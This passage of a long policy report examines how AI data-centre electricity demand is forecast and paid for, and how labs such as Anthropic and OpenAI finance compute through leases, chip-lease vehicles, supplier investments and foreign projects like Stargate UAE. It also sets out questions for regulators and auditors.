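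A minimum bill protects other customers only while it lasts. If a utility recovers the cost of a line evenly over 40 years and the data centre leaves after 12, the utility still has 70% of the cost to recover, unless the exit fee covers it or another customer needs the line. Longer contracts reduce this risk. For example, Microsoft's October 2026 agreement with a NiSource utility in Indiana has an initial term of 20 years and reaches 788 MW in 2031, EconoTimes reported. State regulators still have to review it.

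Developers have reasonable objections to strict terms. A large deposit ties up money years before a site earns anything, which favours Amazon or Google over a smaller operator. A minimum bill can also penalise a data centre for becoming more efficient or reducing its use when the grid is short of power. A commission can limit these problems by letting customers transfer unused capacity and by refunding deposits as customers meet milestones.

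### Federal rules and the ratepayer pledge

On June 18, 2026, FERC, which oversees interstate transmission, found that major grid operators' rules for connecting large loads appeared inadequate. It issued six "show cause" orders, which require the operators to defend their rules or propose better ones. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, the orders cover faster studies, protection against cost shifts between customers, data centres beside power plants, service for flexible loads, and studies of plants built to serve nearby large loads. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them.

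These orders apply to PJM but not to ERCOT, whose grid is largely outside FERC's authority. They also leave state commissions in charge of most retail rates. A federal rule could therefore assign the cost of a transmission line to a utility, and the state would then decide how to divide that cost between a data centre and households.

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI also signed the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their data centres need and to pay for the required grid upgrades, whether or not they use the electricity. The administration expanded the pledge in July as Congress moved to write similar protections into law, according to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026). Congress included such protections in the energy law signed on December 3.

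A commission can publicly hold a company to the pledge, but the pledge cannot replace a contract with the utility. The utility's customer may be a landlord or specialist operator that never signed the pledge. A commission should therefore ask who would pay if that customer went bankrupt, and whether the lab has guaranteed the payments.

### The cost of forecasting too much or too little

When a forecast is too high, households can pay for equipment nobody needs. If the $4.2 billion cost of the lines for OpenAI's Ohio campus fell equally on AEP Ohio's roughly 1.5 million customers instead of on SB Energy, each would owe about $2,800 before interest. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast*, asked PJM's board to intervene against "extraordinary risks to existing customers" from a data-centre "land rush".

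A high forecast can also cause false alarms. ERCOT's December 2024 report, which used the raw requests, projected that Texas would be 6.2% short of the power it needed in the tightest hour of summer 2026. Shortly before July 2026, ERCOT put the chance of an energy emergency in the riskiest hour below 1%. The change is probably due partly to new power plants and batteries and partly to forecast load that didn't arrive.

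When a forecast is too low, the grid may not have enough spare power during a heatwave, and finished data centres may have to wait for a connection. Developers told Rosenberg and colleagues that planning and permitting a data centre in Texas takes about four to six years, and construction another 1.5 to 2.5. ERCOT has noted that some large projects can now be built faster than it can study and approve the transmission they need, so a utility that waits until demand is certain will often start too late.

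PJM lowered its demand forecast for summer 2027 by about 4 GW, which reduced an expected shortfall in its reserves to about 2.6 GW. If the earlier forecast turns out to be right, the shortfall will be about 6.6 GW.

Checking requests can also delay projects that are otherwise ready to connect. When the Texas audit began, 17 data centres and cryptocurrency mines, with a combined planned peak of 6,608 MW, had finished every other ERCOT step and were waiting only for permission to connect. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). A commission could avoid much of this by checking the most advanced projects first and letting them connect as soon as they pass.

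Flexible service would make both errors less expensive. If a data centre agrees to cut its use or run its own generators during the few hours of highest demand, it can connect before the utility has built enough to serve its full load. The utility can then add lines as the load appears. The lab has to accept some interruptions, which is easier for research and training than for serving customers.

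### Questions for the utility and the lab

A commission can order the utility to answer the following questions in a rate or planning case:

1. How much load has each developer requested, and how much of that has a signed contract, a deposit and a named end customer?
2. Which requests might be duplicates, and how did the utility check with neighbouring utilities?
3. What completion rate, ramp and use did the forecast assume, and what were the actual figures for past projects?
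4. Has the utility already discounted the figures that it sent to the grid operator?
5. Which plants and lines would the utility still need if half of the uncontracted load never arrived?
6. For each project, how much of the investment would minimum bills, deposits and exit fees recover if the customer left after one, five or 12 years?
7. Who would pay the rest?

The lab is usually not the utility's customer, so a commission may have to make its answers a condition of service for the site. A lab that is still negotiating for land has good reason not to reveal where. It could give the grid operator a confidential list of candidate sites, and the operator could tell the commission only how many requests overlap. The questions for the lab are:

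1. How many sites is the lab considering for the same block of capacity, and how many does it expect to use?
2. Is its agreement with the developer a commitment or an option, and when can it leave?
3. How much power does its own demand forecast assign to this site in each year, and how does that compare with the developer's request?
4. What share of the site's capacity does it expect to use on average and in the grid's busiest hour?
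5. How much could it switch off in an emergency, for how long and with how much notice?
6. Will it guarantee the minimum bills and exit fee if the developer cannot pay?

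## When partners pay for the capacity

A landlord or project company often applies for a site's electricity because it is also paying for the building. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion. Most of that is for computing that other companies pay for first and Anthropic pays back over years. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's cloud providers and chip partners have also supplied capital or credit support (a promise to cover payments if someone else stops making them). To find out who would lose money if a lab's forecast were wrong, an overseer has to trace who advanced the cash and who guaranteed the payments.

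### Four ways to pay for a lab's compute

| Structure | Who pays upfront | How the money comes back | Who loses if the lab stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract | The cloud company buys or rents the buildings and chips | The lab pays for computing | The cloud company, though it can rent the computers to others |
| Building lease | The landlord, mostly with borrowed money | The tenant's rent repays the loan | The landlord's owners, then its lenders, unless a guarantor pays |
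| Chip-lease vehicle | Investors lend to a company set up to buy the chips | The lab's rent repays the investors | The vehicle's owners, then junior lenders, then any guarantor |
| Supplier investment | A supplier buys the lab's shares or lends it money | The lab's success makes the shares or loan worth more | The supplier, as both investor and seller |

Anthropic uses all four. Its cloud contracts commit it to large minimum payments, but, as Sean points out, it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft only as they deliver capacity. Until then, the cloud companies cover the cost of construction.

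### The vehicle that buys Anthropic's chips

In the best-documented chip lease, reconstructed by Epoch AI, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. AI XPV Platform buys more than 1 GW of Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom supports most of the debt. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that AI XPV Platform's owners put in about $800 million.

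The investors release the money in about 16 stages as racks (cabinets of chips) arrive, and are due to have released around $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic's rent then covers the interest and repays the debt, which has three classes.

| Notes | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
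| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 investors first, and the B investors get what is left. If the proceeds don't fully repay the A1 and A2 investors, Broadcom covers the shortfall, up to $29 billion.

Investors in the B notes charge 2.75 percentage points more than investors in the A2 notes, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the A2 notes also rank ahead of the B notes.

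On October 26, 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a second, larger vehicle, which will provide $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* described it as one of the largest debt deals of the AI build-out. Deliveries should start in 2027. The debt has a first-lien part, with first claim on the equipment, and a second-lien part. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says Broadcom will support an amount equal to the first-lien part but does not give that part's size. If it were 87% of the total, as in the first vehicle, Broadcom would have taken on about $55 billion more.

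Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent in the form of debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contract. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under a separate equipment lease, and Anthropic can cover them with notes. Broadcom never hands over cash. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during a breach, and each quarter's interest joins the debt. After five years, $1 billion of rent would have become

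$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)^20 ≈ $1.56 billion.

An overseer should not add the $42 billion to the rent it replaces, because Anthropic owes that money only once. But the interest is an extra cost.

### Loans for five buildings

Separate investors pay for the data centers that house the chips. At the five sites that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic, project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of IT power. The debt per gigawatt differs between projects, based on Epoch AI's debt and power figures.

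| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.200 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.300 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.250 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.700 billion | $13.3 million |

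The last two may cost more to build, or their developers may have put in less of their own money, which would leave lenders more exposed. An auditor should therefore ask for each project's full budget.

At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options. TeraWulf has promised to fund completion of the buildings. If Fluidstack later stops paying rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return. The lenders still charge 7.75%, which suggests they see risks that Google's promise doesn't remove, such as late construction.

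### Investors that are also suppliers

In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, on top of an earlier $8 billion. Anthropic made its ten-year spending pledge to Amazon in the same agreement. The full $25 billion in new investment would equal 23% of the pledge's current $110.0 billion minimum.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing, so in about May 2029. Amazon receives convertible notes or shares for what Anthropic draws. Late delivery could therefore leave Anthropic short of both compute and cash.

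Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, Rijo reported. Anthropic blacked out the targets. If it missed them, it would have less outside money at the same time as its sales were falling short. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, alongside Anthropic's promise to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

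These investors have limited formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its nonvoting Class N shares as mainly strategic business partners, and the company caps Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. A supplier can still have influence without votes because it decides how quickly to deliver chips.

### What OpenAI's partners carry

OpenAI's deals have changed a great deal since they were announced. The January 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office lists the early terms, but several are out of date.

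Microsoft had a stake of about 27% in OpenAI and OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI has since sold shares to others, which normally reduces an existing holder's percentage. In April 2026 the companies amended their partnership. OpenAI may now offer its products through any cloud company, and the share of revenue it pays Microsoft is capped. If OpenAI stopped buying, Microsoft would need other customers for its computers, and its stake would be worth less.

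Nvidia first planned to invest $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems. In February 2026 OpenAI instead announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia as part of a larger funding round. By August Nvidia was supporting OpenAI mainly with its credit, by promising up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus. In October, trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026) cited media reports of talks about a $250 billion guarantee. An overseer should not record any of this guarantee until Nvidia signs it, and should then ask whether the $250 billion includes the $105 billion.

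In Abilene, Texas, Oracle rents the buildings, owns the chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent. The January letter put OpenAI's purchases from Oracle at $300 billion. When OpenAI dropped its planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took the site, but a replacement tenant would be harder to find in a slump.

CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, had contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025. It borrowed to buy the equipment, so a default by OpenAI would hurt CoreWeave's shareholders first and then its lenders. Nvidia reduces this risk for some cloud companies by investing in them and renting their unused capacity, trend.at reported. According to the January letter, which predates the Ohio lease, partners' borrowing to build data centres for OpenAI came to almost $100 billion.

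### The day the capacity comes online

Several payments and guarantees change when a customer accepts working capacity.

| What changes | Example | What an overseer should record |
|---|---|---|
| Rent starts | Fluidstack pays TeraWulf as it receives each building | Start date and yearly rent, building by building |
| The lease enters the balance sheet | The lab adds an asset and a debt-like liability | The amount that leaves the list of leases not yet commenced |
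| Construction promises end | TeraWulf has finished the building | Any defects or costs still in dispute |
| Rent guarantees begin | Google's support at Lake Mariner starts with the lease | Guarantor, maximum and end date |
| Investors release money | Amazon's credit facility opens as it delivers compute | Amount drawn, and whether as notes or shares |
| The lab drops other capacity | It gives notice on a short-term contract | Capacity gained minus capacity lost |

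Under accounting rules, a lab records a new lease at what the future payments are worth today. Suppose a lab will pay $1 billion at the end of each year for ten years, and the interest rate is 7%. The day before the lease starts, the notes to its accounts list $10 billion of future payments. The day after, its balance sheet shows a liability of about $7.0 billion and an asset of similar size. The payments it owes are the same on both days, so a rise in reported liabilities can just mean that a landlord handed over the leased capacity on time.

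The chip vehicle's debt normally stays off the lab's balance sheet. It moves there only if the lab both controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and stands to take significant losses or gains from it. Accountants then treat the vehicle as part of the lab, as Cape Fear Advisors explains. An auditor should ask for the analysis behind the accounting treatment, and ask again whenever the contracts change, for example if the lab takes over a guarantee.

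There can be a gap between the two kinds of promise. If TeraWulf ran out of money before it finished a building, neither the lease for that building nor Google's support would have started. Lenders would have to rely on TeraWulf and a half-built data centre. Chips and buildings can also be ready at different times, since separate investors finance them, and the lab might owe rent on one while it waits for the other.

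New capacity may add to what a lab has (additional capacity) or replace part of it (substitute capacity). A lab that brings 400 MW online and gives up 300 MW elsewhere has gained only 100 MW. Anthropic has good reason to replace expensive short-term capacity such as SpaceX's. The supplier of the replaced capacity may then rent the computers to another customer, so the industry's total capacity doesn't necessarily fall.

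### A default in year three

Suppose the first chip vehicle had drawn all $34.5 billion and Anthropic had repaid two-fifths of each class of notes before it stopped paying at the start of year three. The vehicle would still owe $18.0 billion on the A1 and A2 notes and $2.7 billion on the B notes, though the real repayment schedule may differ. The result would depend on the price of used chips.

| Racks sell for | Vehicle's owners lose | B investors lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose |
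|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.7 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $14 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.0 billion | Nothing |
| $7 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $11.0 billion | Nothing |

The A1 and A2 investors would lose money only if Broadcom also failed to pay. Broadcom might prefer to take over the lease and find a new user, in which case the B investors could do better than the table suggests. But Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, and used chips would then be cheap, so the bottom rows deserve the most attention.

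Broadcom could also be left with up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, plus interest, and it would lose a customer that trend.at expects to provide about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027.

If Anthropic stopped paying for capacity at Lake Mariner, Fluidstack would still owe rent. If Fluidstack also stopped paying, Google's support would start, and TeraWulf's owners would bear any remaining loss before its lenders did. Google might not mind taking over the building, because it could fill the space with its own chips. The other four projects have different terms, so an auditor should not assume that their losses would fall in the same order.

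Amazon would have lost a buyer committed to at least $110.0 billion, though it could rent the computers to others. It could lose more as an investor. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at September 30, 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Most of that is a paper gain, since Amazon had invested a small fraction of that amount in cash.

### Are the deals circular?

In her letter, Warren accuses OpenAI of "circular spending arrangements". In the worst version of such a deal, a supplier gives a lab $1 billion, the lab spends it on computing it doesn't need from that supplier, and the supplier reports $1 billion of revenue. Both companies appear to grow, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

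Ordinary supplier finance can look similar at first. Makers of aircraft and farm machinery have long lent money to their buyers. An airline repays the loan with money it earns from passengers, so the sale is real even though the seller financed it. Honest loans of this kind can still fail. Around 2000, the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to young phone companies that could not repay because customers arrived later than expected.

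The evidence that separates the two is mostly about cash and outside customers.

| Evidence | Ordinary supplier finance | Illusory demand |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue | Comes mainly from customers with no stake in the lab | Comes largely from its suppliers and investors |
| Supplier's bills | The lab pays mostly in cash | The lab pays in shares or notes, and the supplier keeps extending them |
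| Price | Close to what unrelated buyers pay | Far from it, with no good reason |
| Use of the computers | Paying customers and real research | Idle machines or pointless work |
| Other lenders | Some lend without the supplier's guarantee | Nobody does |
| Timing | Either deal could go ahead alone | The supplier sends money just before a bill for the same amount |

OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts allow a test of the first row. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. But only about 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from two investors, Microsoft ($303 million) and SoftBank ($867 million). Even that 9% isn't necessarily suspect, because investors can also be genuine customers.

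Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon passes the test fairly comfortably. Even if Amazon invested the full $25 billion and Anthropic spent all of it with Amazon, Anthropic would still need at least $85 billion from elsewhere to meet the minimum. Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and most of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. Some of those businesses may themselves depend on money from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a list of the largest customers would show how many.

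Broadcom's notes are harder to defend. They cover all the rent they replace, so Broadcom could report income from the lease for years without collecting cash. The 9% interest rate is somewhat reassuring because it exceeds the 8.5% on the unsupported B notes, so the loan doesn't look like a gift. Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic acknowledged in a filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. A regulator should compare Broadcom's revenue from Anthropic with the cash it receives.

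The B notes are also evidence of some independent confidence in Anthropic. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, relying on Anthropic's rent and the value of the chips. However, this is only 13% of the vehicle's debt.

Suppliers' profits need a separate check because they can include gains on a lab's shares. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain on private investments, mainly from Anthropic. Such a gain follows accounting rules but brings in no cash and could reverse if Anthropic's value fell.

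### Piecing together a lab's position

When a lab publishes no accounts, its partners' filings are often the best substitute. Cape Fear Advisors searched the SEC's database for Anthropic's name and found 999 filings between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before the company had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds that held its shares. This search takes minutes, but it could miss the most useful filings if they don't name the lab.

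Broadcom's April filing, for example, named Anthropic as the user of the computing capacity but not in connection with the financing. In June, its quarterly report gave the maximum of Broadcom's guarantee as $29 billion and described five-year leases to "a customer". The announcement of the chip vehicle named Anthropic as the first lessee. Cape Fear Advisors identified the customer by matching the equipment, lease length and dates. Broadcom's figure was more precise than press reports, which had estimated the guarantee at $30–31 billion.

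Landlords' filings can be more detailed. In July TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 MW in Hawesville, Kentucky, for delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. The lease is worth about $19 billion, or roughly $950 million a year. TeraWulf expected an "investment-grade credit" to support the payments but did not name it, so an overseer could not identify the guarantor from the disclosure.

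What a partner discloses depends on its role:

- A guarantor has to state the most it could pay, before any money it might recover by selling the equipment. Broadcom's $29 billion is therefore a ceiling and not an expected loss.
- A supplier can report one total for all its customers. Google's $462.3 billion cloud backlog, for example, includes Anthropic's contract without identifying it.
- An investor can report a small holding as part of a larger category. A fund for which the same holding is large has to name it.

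Whether a supplier names Anthropic in its filings depends more on the contract's size relative to the supplier's revenue than on its size in dollars. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of seven suppliers' Anthropic contracts to each supplier's revenue. The four whose contracts equalled at least 39% of revenue all named Anthropic in their 2026 filings. Alphabet, at 4.1%, and Microsoft, at 2.1%, did not, although both contracts were far larger than Akamai's, at $11.6 billion. Amazon did name Anthropic, though its contract equalled only 1.5% of revenue. An overseer who relied on filings that name the lab would therefore find many of the smaller deals but miss some of the largest.

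Two companies can also report different values for the same security in good faith. At September 30, 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, and Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the holder and the issuer measure from different positions, but the reason for a $15.7 billion gap is unclear. A reconstruction should include both figures, each labeled with the company that reported it, rather than an average.

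For OpenAI, the method works best when a supplier discloses what percentage of its backlog comes from OpenAI. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or about $281 billion. This figure covers future purchases from one supplier at one date, and an overseer would need Microsoft's latest report to update it. Private partners disclose less. Fluidstack, for instance, files no public accounts with the SEC, so outsiders can see the debt on its landlords' buildings but not how much cash Fluidstack has to pay the rent if Anthropic pays late.

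## When capacity abroad comes online

Foreign partners pay for much of the capacity that frontier labs plan to use outside the United States, and American overseers have less power over those partners than over domestic landlords. As of December 8, 2026, it was unclear whether any of OpenAI's best-known foreign projects was online. The closest to opening was in Abu Dhabi, where builders had finished two buildings.

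### The labs' foreign projects

| Project | Planned capacity | Confirmed working capacity | Owner or funder | Share for local users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE (OpenAI) | 1 GW | None; 200 MW in testing | G42, with SoftBank as a backer | G42 is to get 20% of the chips sent to the country | First phase later than a 2025 target |
| Narvik, Norway (OpenAI, through Microsoft) | 230 MW, perhaps 520 MW | None for OpenAI | Nscale and Aker | No fixed share | 100 MW of buildings due in 2027 |
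| Stargate UK (OpenAI) | 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 | None | Nscale | Meant mainly for British users | Paused in April 2026 |
| India (OpenAI) | 100 MW, perhaps 1 GW | None | Tata Consultancy Services | Unclear | Announced in February 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia (xAI) | 500 MW | None | Humain, a state-backed company | Unclear | Announced in November 2025 |

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the specialist operator Nscale and the industrial group Aker expected to each own half of the site and to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker" without committing to anything. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Nscale never finalized an agreement. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips at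 the site, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment there. The new rental starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

OpenAI may still use the site. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reported that OpenAI would lease the capacity through Microsoft at a lower cost. A register that kept OpenAI's original entry and added Microsoft's would count the same chips twice. The rental might also count towards the $250 billion of cloud services that OpenAI had already promised to buy from Microsoft, so an auditor should check whether the rental adds to OpenAI's commitments.

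Construction figures for Narvik are easy to double-count too. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported that the builder Hent had a 25 MW building under contract and had added two more totaling 75 MW. The report's 100 MW total covers all three buildings.

Stargate UK was always a small project. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) put it at 8,000 chips in north-east England, with room for 31,000. At the 2.1 kW per chip of OpenAI's Abilene campus, 8,000 chips would need about 17 MW and 31,000 would need about 65 MW. OpenAI paused the project and said it would proceed when "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* noted that the project rested on a memorandum of understanding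 with the government. Such documents rarely create a legal duty to build.

In October, Microsoft also withdrew from an agreement to lease capacity at Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton, northeast of London, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reported that grid power for the site had been delayed to the 2030s, though Nscale still intends to build. Six months earlier, The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* had reported that Google would take an Nscale data centre in London. Without an address, it is unclear whether that was the Loughton site.

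The Decoder also reported that OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of infrastructure promises had shrunk to a forecast of about $600 billion. The two figures may cover different periods, but an overseer should ask OpenAI how much of the $1.4 trillion remains before using that figure.

In India, OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' data-centre business. It is unclear how much of the first 100 MW exists. w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026) lists Argentina among the countries where OpenAI has announced a project. Both projects belong on the register's list of announcements until OpenAI or a partner shows a site and a binding contract.

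Anthropic's foreign capacity is harder to locate. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contract value, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026), but we can't tell from that share which country Anthropic's chips will be in. Only about 25,000 of Nscale's 461,000 chips were active on August 31, and its site at Glomfjord in Norway was running six months late. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so some of those models probably run on unannounced foreign computers. Google DeepMind's parent company owns data centres in many countries, so there may be no outside contract to find.

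### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. Its first project, Stargate UAE, accounts for 1 GW. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reported talks with other large American cloud companies about the remaining 4 GW, so that capacity should not be attributed to OpenAI.

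Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI Plan 1 GW Cluster in Abu Dhabi* reports that the Emirati AI company G42 builds the site and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, with Nvidia supplying the computers, Cisco supplying the network, and SoftBank as a backer. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national-security adviser and the president's brother, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. A dispute with G42 could therefore quickly become a dispute with the UAE government.

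Construction has five phases, starting with 200 MW. In October 2025, G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Two months later, the first phase was expected to be finished in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). G42's subsidiary Khazna missed that date by more than two months, announcing on December 8, 2026 that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to commission them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Commissioning means testing the power, cooling and computers, so the buildings were not yet online.

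The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a figure of 500 MW online in 2026, more than the two finished buildings can provide. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) also mentions a 100 MW data centre that the developer is about to deliver in Ajman. That site needs its own entry because it is in a different emirate.

### Chip licences and their conditions

The UAE cannot import the most advanced American AI chips without a US export licence. The first large approvals came in October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that they covered chips for American companies with data centres in the country but excluded G42. A month later, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

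G42's licence would not fill the first phase. At 2.1 kW per chip,

35,000 × 2.1 kW ≈ 74 MW,

or just over a third of 200 MW. Nvidia also uses "GB300" for a module with two chips, and if the licence counts modules it covers about 147 MW. The buildings therefore probably need chips that an American operator is licensed to bring in, or a further licence for G42. An overseer should ask who holds the licence for each hall, because the conditions may differ.

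G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau said it would monitor compliance, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, called the UAE's own framework for access to the technology a global benchmark. When the US Commerce Department announced the campus, Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate data centres there.

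The public cannot judge these terms without more detail. An overseer should ask who can enter the data halls, who can log in remotely, how often someone counts the chips, and which breaches would stop further shipments. The first chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, so the conditions should already have produced some reports.

### Investment in return for chips

Tom's Hardware described an agreement that lets the UAE buy up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year and commits it to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. (This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's $1.4 trillion.) Each side would match the other dollar for dollar. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that the first licences followed "concrete plans" for a reciprocal amount of investment, so American officials seem to have treated the promise of investment as a condition for the licences.

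It is unclear what the UAE has to match. Running 500,000 chips at 2.1 kW each would take about 1.05 GW, and hardware for a site of that size costs roughly $30 billion at Epoch AI's averages. But the promised $1.4 trillion over ten years is $140 billion a year. Either the promise covers far more than chips, or "dollar for dollar" applies only to some of the money.

An overseer should ask for a list of investments with the date, recipient and amount paid, and should leave out projects the UAE had already agreed to fund before May 2025. The list should show share purchases in a separate column. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that funds in the region were discussing a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI. If they took part, the money might pay for American data centres, but it could equally pay for salaries or for rent in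 Abu Dhabi.

### Exposure to Iranian attack

*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that in April 2026, a month after the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target. The video mapped Stargate beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed.

In September Reuters reported that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites across the country. The ideas include underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, according to Stan's account of the report. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the design, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Khazna's December announcement included preparations for the next phase at the existing campus, so work there has not stopped. A register should still mark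 the location of the remaining 800 MW as unconfirmed.

Dispersal would also make the capacity figures harder to interpret. If G42 built spare halls to take over after an attack, total capacity would rise, but OpenAI would have no more computing power on an ordinary day.

### Is foreign capacity additional?

To tell whether a foreign site is additional or substitute capacity, an overseer can compare what the lab would have with the site and without it:

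additional capacity = foreign capacity the lab can use − other capacity it gives up because of the site.

The capacity a lab gives up includes contracts it cancels, options it lets lapse and home sites it quietly drops. Suppose a lab needs 10 GW and has contracts for 9 GW at home, 3 GW of which it can cancel. It then gains 2 GW abroad.

| Case | Capacity if the lab cancels nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
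| Demand stays at 10 GW | 9 + 2 = 11 GW | 1 GW to spare, so it can cancel up to 1 GW at home |
| Demand rises to 12 GW | 9 + 2 = 11 GW | 1 GW short, so it has no reason to cancel |
| Demand stays at 10 GW and local users get half the site | 9 + 1 = 10 GW | Exactly enough, with nothing to cancel |
| Demand rises to 12 GW and local users get half the site | 9 + 1 = 10 GW | 2 GW short |

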